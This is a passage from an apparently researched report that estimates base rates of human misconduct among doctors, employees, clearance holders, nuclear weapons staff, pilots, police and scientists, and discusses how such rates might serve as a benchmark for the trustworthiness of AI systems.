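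The FSMB objects to such rankings. According to HealthLeaders, its president, Humayun Chaudhry, argued that boards differ too much in money, autonomy, legal constraints and staffing to be compared. That may be a fair defence of a poorly funded board, but it also implies that disciplinary rates depend on more than doctors' conduct. Wisconsin's regulator, by contrast, publicised its board's eighth place in *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients* (2023). Connecticut's board had ranked 37th, which matched concerns its members already had, according to Connecticut Public's *Ranking of Connecticut medical board’s ‘serious disciplinary actions’ echoes members’ concerns* (2021).

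For *Empowering Change*, McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026) surveyed 106 board members and staff before a workshop. Of those who answered the relevant questions, about 84% wanted some uniformity between boards and 64% thought boards needed to improve how they investigate and judge egregious wrongdoing. The respondents had signed up for a conference on medical regulation, so they may be more reform-minded than their colleagues. McIntosh and colleagues also note that many people in the field dispute whether Public Citizen's figures reveal a problem.

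Because boards rely on complaints, recorded rates also depend on who complains. Law360's *The Bar's Unasked Question About Race and Atty Discipline* describes a California study in which 46% of Black lawyers and 32% of white lawyers received at least one complaint between 1990 and 2009. The study linked Black lawyers' higher rates of probation and disbarment to the larger number of complaints against them, but could not establish why Black male lawyers received more.

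Hospital records partly show how often licensing boards leave known cases unsanctioned. Since 1990, hospitals and similar organisations have restricted or removed the privileges of 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days. Oshel and Steinbrook found that only 51.8% of these doctors had ever faced any licensing action, even a reprimand. Among 933 doctors whom their peers had judged an immediate threat to health or safety, 54.1% had faced one. Some of these cases concerned competence rather than misconduct, and hospitals can be wrong. Even so, the boards' records probably omit many problems that hospitals know about.

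### Why malpractice payments are a poor proxy

By the end of 2023, 9,837 US doctors had five or more malpractice payments in the NPDB, and 75% of them had never had a board action. Public Citizen treats this as further evidence of lax boards. Some of these doctors probably deserved a sanction, but a payment doesn't establish that anyone broke a rule knowingly or recklessly.

The National Practitioner Data Bank's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026) defines a malpractice payment as one that settles or satisfies a written claim over providing care or failing to provide it. Such claims are mostly about error and skill. The FSMB says insurers may settle without deciding who was at fault, and sometimes without consulting the doctor. The number of payments also depends on a doctor's specialty, patients, location and years in practice, so a careful surgeon who performs dangerous operations for 30 years could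 have several.

Counting malpractice payments as misconduct would also more than double the number of cases recorded against doctors. In 2014–18, adverse actions against doctors were slightly less common than malpractice payments, according to Urology Times.

Payments are also an incomplete measure of bad care. A federal study that Oshel and Steinbrook cite estimated that 59,000 hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered preventable harm in one month of 2008. Some misconduct, such as billing an insurer for treatment that never took place, may injure no patient and lead to no malpractice claim.

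A malpractice payment is better evidence of misconduct when the claim alleges a deliberate act. *Nurses seldom disciplined for sexual misconduct, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes 33 nurses whose sexual misconduct with patients had led to malpractice payments. State nursing boards had not disciplined 16 of them.

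## Employee fraud, and grave acts by people with high clearance

Most employees don't answer to a licensing authority. When a bookkeeper steals from a company, the employer investigates, chooses the punishment and often decides whether anyone outside hears about it. Evidence on ordinary workplace fraud therefore comes from investigators' accounts, companies' private files and hotline logs. Cases involving people who could do catastrophic harm on their own, such as spies and airline pilots, attract far more attention, but so few are known that any rate is rough.

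### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has collected cases since 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is based on an online survey in which examiners described the single largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means deliberately misusing an employer's resources for personal gain. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

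The median fraud cost $104,000 and lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A fifth cost $1 million or more. Examiners were asked to describe their largest case, so these figures overstate the size of a typical fraud. About 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years, and most of those cases were presumably much smaller than the one they described.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half the tips came from employees, and most of the rest from customers and vendors. Frauds uncovered by surveillance had lasted a median of six months, compared with 24 months for those employers learned about from the police. That suggests monitoring shortens frauds, although studies of restaurant and call-centre staff test its effect more directly.

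Of the offenders, 88% had no known fraud charge, 6% had been charged but not convicted, and 4% had a previous conviction. ACFE rightly concludes that criminal background checks alone would not have prevented most of these frauds. But a clean record doesn't show that the fraud was a first offence. Employers referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so about 39% of cases ended in one. At that rate, an employee caught in an earlier fraud would more likely than not have avoided a criminal record. The share of all employees with a fraud conviction may also be well below 4%, in which case the checks would still have some predictive value.

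Employers have become less willing to involve the police. They referred 69% of cases in ACFE's 2008 survey. In the latest survey, 35% of employers that made no referral cited fear of bad publicity. Convictions for employee fraud could therefore fall even if employees behaved no differently.

The survey counts fraud cases but not the employees who could have committed them, so it can't show what share of employees commit fraud or which employees pose the greatest risk. For example, only about 10% of the frauds involved someone in their first year with the employer, but first-year staff may be a small part of the workforce.

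### The estimate that fraud costs 5% of revenue

ACFE's best-known figure, that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, is the examiners' opinion, not a measurement of losses in a representative group of organisations. Examiners know about the frauds they have investigated, mostly at organisations that had reason to investigate, and they have to guess how much fraud goes undetected and how many organisations have little or none.

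ACFE applies the 5% to the world's gross product and gets more than $5.5 trillion a year. The cases in the survey add up to about $3.4 billion, or about 0.06% of that. The 5% is also a share of revenue, which includes everything businesses sell to one another, while gross product counts only the value each business adds. 5% of the world's revenue would therefore be considerably more than $5.5 trillion.

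ACFE has been fairly open about these limits. Its *Report to the Nations* (2018) presented the projection under the heading "Projecting Total Fraud Losses Based on Imperfect Data", and the 2026 edition accepts that the extent of fraud "may never be fully measurable". Even an accurate figure would not be a base rate of misconduct, because one executive or several hundred clerks could steal the same 5% of a company's revenue.

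### Companies' own files and hotlines

Internal records come closer to a count of cases. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) analysed the confidential records of several large multinational firms and found an average of more than two internally substantiated cases of misconduct per firm per week. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, public enforcement data would suggest one case per firm about every four years and four months. At two a week, a firm would substantiate about 450 cases in that time.

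Many of those 450 cases may have been matters an employer could reasonably settle itself, so the ratio doesn't mean regulators missed 449 prosecutions. Soltes still concludes that enforcement statistics significantly underestimate serious malfeasance. Internal files also omit misconduct that nobody noticed, which may include most corporate fraud if *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* (2023) is right.

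The rate implied by two cases a week depends on the size of the firm. It would be about one case per 1,000 employees a year (0.1%) at a firm with 100,000 employees, and about five per 1,000 (0.5%) at a firm with 20,000. A few large multinationals are also a poor guide to rates at small businesses, where many people work.

Hotline reports have a clearer denominator. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, the highest on record. NAVEX sells hotline and compliance services, and the sample consists of 4,052 of its own customers that received at least ten reports during the year (Morrison, *Benchmarking*, 2026). Leaving out customers with fewer reports probably raises the median.

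The average is higher still, at 3.1 reports per 100 employees. The organisations covered received 2.37 million reports and, according to a NAVEX press release (2026), employ 77 million people. Because the average is nearly twice the median, some large employers must receive reports at well above the median rate.

A report is only an allegation, and several may concern the same person. NAVEX also sees high volumes partly as evidence of "stronger reporting cultures". A company where people trust the hotline could therefore have more reports and less misconduct than one where they are afraid to use it. At the median rate, a firm with 100,000 employees would receive 1,650 reports a year, while Soltes's average of two substantiated cases a week comes to about 100 a year. Dividing the second figure by the first wouldn't give the share of reports that prove true, because the firms are different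 and Soltes may have counted a narrower range of conduct.

### Espionage by clearance holders

The US government investigates people's backgrounds before clearing them to see classified information. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses public sources to analyse 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. The study comes from PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. Besides people convicted of espionage, it includes those who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if the evidence of espionage was clear.

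Many of the 209 had no clearance. Of the 67 who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance at the time, 29 did not, and one person's status is unknown. Those without a clearance often worked with an accomplice who had one, or passed on unclassified material. Six relied on secrets they remembered or documents they had kept from an earlier job.

The number of clearance holders is less certain. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counts 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, of whom 2,949,756 had access. ClearanceJobs (2021) says the report became public through a freedom of information request. No complete official count existed before 2010, and Judicial Watch, an advocacy group, cites a later official count of 4.9 million. GAO (2025), which audits federal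 agencies for Congress, found more than 60% of the clearance-vetting data it reviewed unreliable. Its review covered matters such as processing times, but the finding is also a reason for caution about the headcount.

Assuming that the 2019 figure is roughly right for the whole period, the calculation is:

37 people ÷ 26 years ÷ 4.24 million clearance holders ≈ 0.34 per million per year

There is about one new known spy a year for every 3 million clearance holders, or one in 150,000 over a 20-year career. Counting only people with actual access raises the yearly rate to about one in 2 million.

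The rate is higher among people with higher clearance. Twenty-six of the 37 held a Top Secret clearance, and about 1.38 million people were eligible at that level in 2019. That is a rate of one in 1.4 million a year, compared with one in 6.8 million for the lower levels. The government vets people more thoroughly for Top Secret clearance, so the difference probably reflects opportunity. People with that clearance hold secrets that are worth more to a foreign government, and they may also be watched more closely.

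Not every case belongs in the catastrophic grade. The authorities caught a quarter of the 67 before they had passed anything on, and the study also covers leaks to the press and breaches of export controls. But the count leaves out spies whom nobody has caught or publicly identified. Marta Rita Velazquez, a lawyer who worked for several government agencies, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but her case was not made public until 2013. Some people who began spying in the 2000s may still have been undetected when the study ended. If the authorities find only one spy in ten, the true rate is about one in 300,000 a year.

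Delayed discovery may also explain part of the apparent decline in spying since the Cold War. Fifty clearance holders began spying in the 1980s, or five a year, compared with 1.4 a year afterwards. Herbig attributes some of the 1980s peak to young servicemen who tried to become spies and often failed.

### Removals from nuclear weapons duty

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program screens people who work with nuclear weapons and continues to evaluate them on the job. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) reports that the programme covered about 66,500 people in 1990 and had permanently removed less than 4% of its members a year for several years. This rate is not directly comparable with an espionage rate of one in 3 million, because removal is "not punitive" and can be for reasons such as poor physical or mental health. Commanders handle any discipline separately.

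Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the programme's figures for 1975 to 1990. There were about 66,000 removals over 1.65 million person-years, or 4% a year.

| Reason for removal | Removals, 1975–90 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 1.2% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 0.8% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 0.6% |
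| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 0.6% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 0.4% |
| Negligence or delinquency on duty | 5,146 | 0.3% |

The share of removals that were for misconduct depends on how one classifies drug abuse. If it is a health problem, the share is between 16% and 24%, depending on how much of the negligence was reckless. But people who take illegal drugs are knowingly breaking a serious military rule, and counting drug abuse as misconduct raises the share to about half. Across these classifications, the rate of misconduct is between 0.6% and 2.2% a year.

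The programme removed 1,900 people in 1990. Abrams infers that at least that many unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, but this confuses incidence with prevalence. The number present on a given day depends on how long each person served after becoming unreliable. If it took six months on average to remove them, there would have been about 950 at a time, plus an unknown number whom the programme never identified.

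Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, describes an army missile battalion in which 23 reported drug users stayed in the programme because there was no hard evidence against them. Colleagues could have helped by reporting what they saw, as they do in company fraud cases, but a defence official told GAO that such reports rarely alerted supervisors to problems.

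These rates are for a Cold War workforce. The yearly removal rate fell from 4.9% in 1983 to 2.9% in 1990. Abrams thinks this was mainly because the military had introduced drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy. The programme still exists, under the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which was last amended in 2022. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), members now face drug tests, and some also face random polygraph examinations.

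### Deliberate crashes by airline pilots

The available count for pilots is second-hand. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Humans are very reliable agents* cites a Wikipedia list of eight pilot suicides on commercial flights in 50 years, out of roughly a billion flights. That is about one deliberate crash per 125 million flights, or one in 250 million per pilot per flight, with two pilots on each flight.

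If airlines employed an average of 200,000 pilots over those 50 years, which is only an assumption, about one pilot in 1.25 million deliberately crashed an aircraft each year. The commenter acknowledges that some of the eight cases are ambiguous. Leaving out three would lower the rate per flight to one in 200 million.

### How uncertain these rates are

The underlying rates would be uncertain even if every case were known, because the number of rare events varies by chance from one period to the next. The ranges below are 95% intervals from a Poisson model, which is the usual way to estimate this uncertainty and treats cases as independent events with a constant average rate.

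| Act | Known cases | Exposure | Observed rate | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance holder begins spying, 1990–2015 | 37 | 110 million person-years | 1 in 3 million a year | 1 in 4.2 million to 1 in 2.2 million |
| Pilot deliberately crashes an airliner, over 50 years | 8 | 1 billion flights | 1 in 125 million flights | 1 in 290 million to 1 in 63 million |
| Nuclear weapons worker sets off a weapon without authority, 1975–90 | 0 | 1.65 million person-years | None observed | Up to 1 in 550,000 a year |

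The top of the range for eight cases is more than four times the bottom, and with no cases the data give only an upper limit. If the true rate had been high enough to produce an average of three unauthorised detonations over those years, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none (e^−3). Three events in 1.65 million person-years is one per 550,000, which for a workforce of 66,500 would mean one detonation about every eight years. The clean record is therefore weak evidence about individual staff. It also reflects the safeguards around them, since even people in the programme's most sensitive posts need others to launch a weapon.

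Choosing a group because something went wrong in it can distort a rate even more than chance does. The Bangor submarine base in Washington State had 1,024 people in the reliability programme. Between July 1989 and January 1990, two submarine crew members from the base committed murders. One killed an elderly couple, and the other shot two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. That is a rate of about one murderer in 500 people in little more than six months. But Abrams wrote about Bangor because of these killings. If these two had been the only murderers in the entire programme that year, the rate would have been about one in 38,000.

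The Poisson model assumes that cases are independent, but they are not always. Velazquez recruited Ana Belen Montes, a fellow student who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and spied for 17 years. Of the Americans who began spying after 1990, 40% were recruited, two-fifths of them by family or friends. When one spy recruits another, cases cluster, so the true range for espionage is wider than the one in the table.

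## How far misconduct is concentrated in a few people

The rates so far are averages over whole occupations, which can hide large differences between people. About a third of financial advisers with misconduct records are repeat offenders, so some advisers are probably much more likely to commit misconduct than others. Complaints against doctors and police officers cluster similarly. But incidents also cluster by chance, and many well-known statistics about "bad apples" don't account for this.

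### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the share of incidents that the worst 1% or 10% of people account for. It depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, a paper on how crime clusters in particular places, recommend the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same number of incidents and close to 1 if one person has them all. To calculate it, rank *n* people from the fewest incidents (*i* = 1) to the most (*i* = *n*), and let *y*ᵢ be each person's share of the total:

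G = (2 × Σ *i* *y*ᵢ − *n* − 1) ÷ *n*

In their example, ten places have 100 crimes between them, from 22 in the worst place to one in the safest. The worst two places account for 40% of the crimes, and the Gini coefficient is 0.39.

Both measures exaggerate concentration when there are fewer incidents than people, because an incident can't be divided. If ten people have five incidents between them, the incidents are spread as evenly as possible when five people have one each, yet the Gini coefficient is 0.5. Bernasco and Steenbeek correct for this by comparing the data with the most even distribution possible. For *c* incidents among *n* people, where *c* is less than *n*, the corrected Gini coefficient is 1 − (1 − G) × *n*/*c*, which is 0 in this example.

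### Clustering by chance

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees with identical risk and 100 incidents of misconduct a year. If each incident involves one person, at most a tenth of the staff are responsible for all the incidents. If the firm dismissed them and their replacements carried the same risk, it would still have about 100 incidents the next year.

If everyone has the same risk and incidents are independent, the number of incidents per person should follow a Poisson distribution. If the average is *m* incidents per person, the chance that someone has exactly *k* is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!. Here *m* is 0.1, so about 905 of the 1,000 employees would have no incidents, 90 would have one and five would have two or more. The worst 1% would account for about 15% of incidents. The Gini coefficient would be 0.91, but the corrected version would be only 0.09.

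Concentration of this kind shrinks as the period gets longer. Over ten years the same firm would have 1,000 incidents, and the worst tenth of employees would account for about 30% of them instead of all. *Accident Proneness* (Haight, 2001), a history of the idea that some people are prone to accidents, gives a real example from Britain in 1952. About 200,000 vehicles were in injury accidents that year, so at most 3% of the country's six million licensed drivers had all the accidents. In an average hour, 25 drivers, or one in 240,000, had all of that hour's accidents.

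### Testing for real differences

Statisticians worked out how to separate luck from real differences by studying factory accidents. Haight describes records of 647 women making shells in 1918. If they had all run the same risk, their accidents would have followed a Poisson distribution, with about 406 women having none and eight having three or more. The actual numbers were 447 and 26. The variance was about one and a half times the mean, whereas in a Poisson distribution the two are equal.

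Greenwood and Yule showed in 1920 that accidents would be concentrated among some women if each had a steady risk that differed from the others', or if all started with the same risk and each accident made another more likely. The data came from several factories and periods, so some of the women may also have had more dangerous work. A poor fit to the Poisson distribution therefore rules out risk that was both identical and independent, but it doesn't identify the cause.

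A more informative test is to rank people by their incidents in one year and compare their records the next. If the clustering was luck, the worst group will have an average record the following year. Haight cites a study of South African railway workers in which the men with the most accidents in their first year did not differ significantly from the others over the next three. He doubted that anyone could measure accident proneness usefully, though a later meta-analysis, *Accident proneness, does it exist?*, found more people with repeated accidents than chance would produce. Even when one year's incidents predict the next year's, the reason could be the person's character or a risky job that the person still holds.

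### Complaints and claims against doctors

*Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) covers 18,907 formal complaints that patients made about 11,148 doctors to health ombudsmen in Australia between 2000 and 2011. About 3% of all practising doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter.

Past complaints strongly predicted future ones. A doctor's chance of another complaint within a year was 38% after a third complaint, 59% after a fifth, and 97% after ten or more. These estimates adjust for specialty, age and sex, but not for how many patients each doctor saw.

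The ombudsmen generally don't rule on whether a complaint is justified, and 61% of these complaints were about clinical care. Only 3% were allegations of sexual contact or a sexual relationship. The results were similar when Bismark and colleagues counted only the more serious complaints, but those included complaints about poor clinical care too. The study is therefore better evidence of which doctors upset or fail their patients than of which ones knowingly break rules.

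Paid malpractice claims in the US are also mostly about error and skill, but a national register makes the data unusually complete. Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, analysed 66,426 claims paid between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of doctors accounted for 32% of these claims. Among doctors with at least one paid claim, 16% had more than one, but less than 4% would have if all doctors had faced the same risk.

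*Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) used claims from 2009–13 to predict those from 2014–18. Of doctors with no claims in the first period, 3.3% had at least one in the second, compared with 12.4% of those with one earlier claim and 37% of those with three or more. The pattern was the same in states that publish doctors' claims and states that don't, so lawyers pursuing doctors with known records probably don't explain it. *Physicians with multiple paid medical malpractice claims* (Black, Hyman and Lerner, 2019) concluded that bad luck is very unlikely to explain three or more claims in five years, even in high-risk specialties.

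Yet 83% of the doctors with a claim in 2014–18 had none in 2009–13, although some may not have been practising then. *Doctors With Multiple Malpractice Claims, Disciplinary Actions, and Complaints* (Studdert, 2017) compares the problem to predicting suicide. People who die by suicide are much more likely than others to have been depressed, but most depressed people don't die by suicide, so depression is a poor predictor of suicide.

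### Complaints against Chicago police

A common estimate is that 2% of police officers account for half of all known misconduct. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, tested this idea on 11,283 Chicago officers over five years. They compared the real complaints with a simulation that assigned the same number of complaints to officers at random. The 2% of officers with the most complaints had 14.4% of the total, about twice the share expected by chance. For complaints about the use of force, which are rarer, the top 2% had 26.2%, compared with 18.3% expected by chance.

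| Incidents | Group | Actual share | Share if everyone had the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints against Australian doctors | Worst 3% | 49% | About 20% |
| Paid claims against US doctors | Worst 1% | 32% | About 17% |
| All complaints against Chicago police | Worst 2% | 14.4% | About 7% |
| Force complaints against Chicago police | Worst 2% | 26.2% | 18.3% |
| Force complaints against Chicago police | Worst 10% | 70% | About 55% |

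The chance figures for doctors and for the worst 10% of officers are Poisson approximations. The Australian figure is the roughest because it assumes that a fifth of doctors received complaints, averaging a little under two each.

Chalfin and Kaplan then estimated how much removing the worst officers would reduce complaints. They ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by their complaints during an 18-month probationary period, and simulated replacing the worst 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking. *Removing 'bad apples' from police forces* (2021), the American Society of Criminology's summary of the published version, reports that this would have reduced complaints by 4.6% over the next ten years, and complaints about force by 6.1%. Ranking officers on five years of complaints raised the reduction to 16%. Chicago was dismissing only about 0.2% of its officers a year, so removing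 a tenth of them would have been drastic.

These reductions are small partly because officers with bad early records did not differ much from other officers later on. Those at the 90th percentile for early force complaints went on to have 2.76 complaints each over ten years, compared with 1.67 for the median officer. The simulation leaves out deterrence, so the benefit would be larger if seeing colleagues dismissed led other officers to behave better.

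Most complaints are also never proved. In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) report that investigators in Chicago upheld only 3.1% of on-duty complaints between 2010 and 2018. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which officers would have an upheld complaint of on-duty misconduct, such as excessive force or a wrongful arrest, within two years. About 1.9% of all officers had one, compared with 12.3% of officers in the top 1% of predicted risk. But the top 5% made up only 22% of the officers who had an upheld complaint.

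### Bad actors or bad situations

On one reading of this evidence, a few people are persistently worse than their colleagues and cause trouble wherever they work. Rozema and Schanzenbach, in *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, found that the 1% of Chicago officers with the most civilian allegations generated almost five times as many lawsuit payouts as expected, and over four times the damages. According to the American Economic Association, replacing those 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city more than $6 million between 2009 and 2014. This conflicts less with Chalfin and Kaplan's result than it seems to, because 1% of officers generating payouts at five times the average rate would still account for only about 5% of payouts.

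The overlap between misconduct at work and misconduct elsewhere is better evidence of stable differences between people. Stoddard and colleagues found that officers at high risk of on-duty misconduct also tended to be at high risk off duty, with off-duty complaints including domestic incidents and drunken altercations. An officer's beat can't easily explain this overlap, though trauma from the job might. They also found that measures of activity, such as arrests and guns recovered, explained less than half of the variation in predicted on-duty risk, so high-risk officers were not simply the busiest ones.

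An alternative explanation is that situations and workplaces cause much of the misconduct, and that people who stay in bad situations are mistaken for bad people. Plastic surgeons in the Australian study had twice the risk of a repeat complaint that general practitioners had, and a difference in conscientiousness probably doesn't explain that gap. Chalfin and Kaplan could not control for officers' precincts, shifts or duties, and they point out that an officer who keeps the same assignment may keep attracting complaints because of it.

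Evidence from mergers between financial firms suggests that advisers pick up misconduct from new co-workers, but the evidence on police is mixed. Among about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police between 2011 and 2014, a 10% increase in peers' past misconduct raised a person's own later misconduct by 8%. That estimate relies on people who moved between peer groups, which helps to separate the influence of colleagues from the tendency of similar people to work together. Simpson and Kirk, in *Is police misconduct contagious?*, found no such effect in Dallas. They identified which officers had worked together from joint responses to more than a million emergency calls. Both results could be right, because attending the same calls may matter less than belonging to the same team.

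In several settings, a small group of people seems to carry a high risk of misconduct, but most incidents involve people whose records would not have marked them as high-risk. Stoddard and colleagues found that misconduct rates differed little between the officers with the lowest predicted risk and those at the 80th percentile.

### The median person and the mean

When a minority has a much higher risk than everyone else, the mean is higher than the typical person's rate. In the earlier example of recruits, where 5% had an 8% yearly risk and the rest 0.1%, the mean was about 0.5% but the median was 0.1%. An AI system that matched the mean would be less trustworthy than 95% of the staff. If it replaced all the staff, total misconduct would stay the same, whereas a system that matched the median would cut it by four-fifths.

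The malpractice data give a rough idea of how wide this gap can be. Greenwood and Yule's model assumes that individual risks follow a gamma distribution, with a shape parameter *k* that is smaller when people differ more. Under that model, someone with *x* past incidents should have (*k* + *x*) ÷ *k* times the future rate of someone with none. Hyman and colleagues found that one past claim multiplied a doctor's risk by 3.7, which implies that *k* is about 0.37. The model predicts a ratio of 6.4 for two past claims, close to the 6.7 they observed. At that value of *k*, the median doctor's rate is about a third of the mean.

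Differences between specialties account for some of that gap, and deliberate misconduct may have a different distribution. The gap looks smaller for the Chicago police. If the riskiest 5% account for 22% of officers with upheld complaints, the other 95% still have 82% of the average rate. The median officer's rate is probably somewhat lower than that, because no prediction model captures all the differences between people.

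"Human-level" could therefore mean matching either the mean risk or the median risk, and the median standard may be up to several times stricter. The mean better indicates how much misconduct would follow if AI systems took over a whole occupation's work. The median is closer to what an employer expects of one trusted colleague. However, thousands of copies of an AI model may share the same propensities, in which case misconduct would be concentrated in certain model versions rather than in certain individuals. The median of people's *records* would be a poor standard for either purpose. About 84% of the Chicago officers had no force complaints in five years, so the median record is zero, and a system could match it only by never generating a complaint.

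## Research misconduct: what scientists admit and what papers reveal

Most scientists don't need a licence to work, so no board keeps a disciplinary register of them. The evidence on research misconduct comes instead from anonymous surveys, checks on scientific papers, and the small number of cases that universities and governments investigate. These sources give rates from about 8% of researchers to fewer than one in 10,000. The rates differ so much partly because the sources measure different things, and partly because officials prove very few cases.

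The US federal rule on research misconduct covers three offences. A researcher who invents data or results and then records or publishes them commits fabrication. Falsification means distorting the record of real research, either by tampering with the equipment, materials or procedures or by altering or leaving out data. Plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas, methods, findings or wording without crediting them. Many studies leave out plagiarism because it doesn't put false findings into the literature. Questionable research practices, such as citing only the studies that support one's own conclusion, bias or misreport research but fall short of these offences.

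### What scientists admit

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009), the first meta-analysis of surveys on research misconduct, pooled 18 surveys. In the seven that asked scientists about their own conduct, 1.97% of respondents (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.5%) admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. In the twelve that asked about colleagues, 14.1% knew of someone who had done so.

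The admission rate also depends on the wording of the question. In surveys that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", only 1.06% of scientists admitted it. Scientists were more likely to admit that they had "modified" results to improve the outcome than that they had reported results they knew to be untrue. Some of those who admitted modifying results may have only removed faulty measurements, so the 2% probably includes conduct that an investigating committee would excuse.

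*Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, a survey of about 70 academics in eastern Uganda, shows how much the wording of questions can change the rate of admitted falsification among the same people. One person (1.4%) answered yes to "Have you ever falsified data?", but 14 (20%) answered yes to at least one of several questions used to measure falsification, including questions about changing data before or after analysis.

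Fanelli argues that surveys of scientists' own conduct underestimate misconduct because a reputation for honesty matters so much in a scientific career. Among postdoctoral researchers at one Californian university, 3.4% admitted having modified data, while 17% were prepared to drop or cherry-pick data to improve their results. Willingness is weaker evidence than conduct, since many of the 17% may never have acted on it, but the higher figure suggests that the 3.4% were not alone in their values.

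Later pooled estimates are similar. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites three meta-analyses, the latest from 2021, in which 2% to 3% of researchers admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and 10% to 13% admitted questionable practices.

### Many witnesses to one offender

Scientists report far more misconduct by colleagues than by themselves, but this gap could arise even if every offender answered surveys honestly, because many people can know of the same case. If one member of a department of 30 invents data and everybody finds out, 29 people (97%) can truthfully report a colleague's misconduct, while only one (3%) has any to admit.

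The two figures in Fanelli's meta-analysis are compatible. Suppose that 2% of scientists have falsified data, and that each scientist knows the work of eight colleagues well enough to notice if they did. The chance that at least one of the eight has falsified data is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%, close to the 14% that the surveys found. If scientists noticed only one offender in five, each would need to know the work of nearly 40 colleagues to produce the same figure. That is less plausible, so a detection rate that low would suggest that some offenders had denied falsifying data.

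Witnesses can also be mistaken about what they saw, or apply a stricter standard to colleagues than to themselves. In a Gallup survey of US scientists, reviewers read descriptions of 265 suspected incidents and decided that 24% did not meet the federal definition of misconduct.

### The Dutch survey and its critics

The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity produced much higher figures. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 6,813 researchers in every discipline about their conduct over the previous three years. It estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data or results, 4.2% had falsified them, and 8.3% had done at least one.

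The Dutch rate covers three years rather than a whole career, so it should have been lower than Fanelli's if nothing else had differed. The most likely explanation is that the survey asked its two questions on misconduct using randomized response, in which chance partly decides the answer so that no reply reveals what the respondent did. This may have drawn out more honest answers, but the method can also fail. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, found that two versions of it did not reduce misreporting by people who had cheated in dice games.

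In the Dutch results, the 8.3% of researchers who had invented or altered data is almost the sum of the 4.3% and 4.2% who had done each, which implies that only about 0.2% had done both. This is odd, because someone who invents data is probably more likely than other people to alter it as well. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a larger overlap, but the pattern suggests that the estimates are quite noisy.

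*Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports a national survey of 31,206 researchers, of whom 7,291 responded. Only 0.2% to 0.3% reported fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Dutch rate for fabrication alone is at least 14 times as high. Conduct is unlikely to differ that much between two rich countries with similar universities, so the way the surveys asked their questions probably accounts for most of the gap.

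In *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, 1.1% of British biologists admitted plagiarism when asked directly. A list experiment, which asks people only how many items on a list apply to them, gave an estimate of 4.2%. But the same technique produced a negative rate for taking other people's ideas, which is impossible, so the 4.2% is not reliable either.

Most Dutch universities declined to support the national survey. Erasmus Magazine's *Largest research into scientific integrity ever, but many universities do not participate* reports that only five universities and three university medical centres supported it. Utrecht and Eindhoven preferred to wait for an evaluation of the national code of conduct. Erasmus University had already surveyed its own staff, and objected that the national survey would give no results for individual universities. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study reveals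 extent of misconduct in the Netherlands* (2021) reports another objection, that the questions focused too much on misconduct and could bias the results. The organisers added questions in response, but the boycott continued.

The boycott probably reduced participation, and the organisers noticed that many recipients never opened the emails. The response rate was 21% at the institutions that supported the survey, the only ones for which Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate it reliably. If no non-respondents had fabricated or falsified anything, the true rate at those institutions would be about 1.8% rather than 8.3%. The survey could also have underestimated the rate, since people who have fabricated or falsified data have a reason not to answer.

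### Questionable practices

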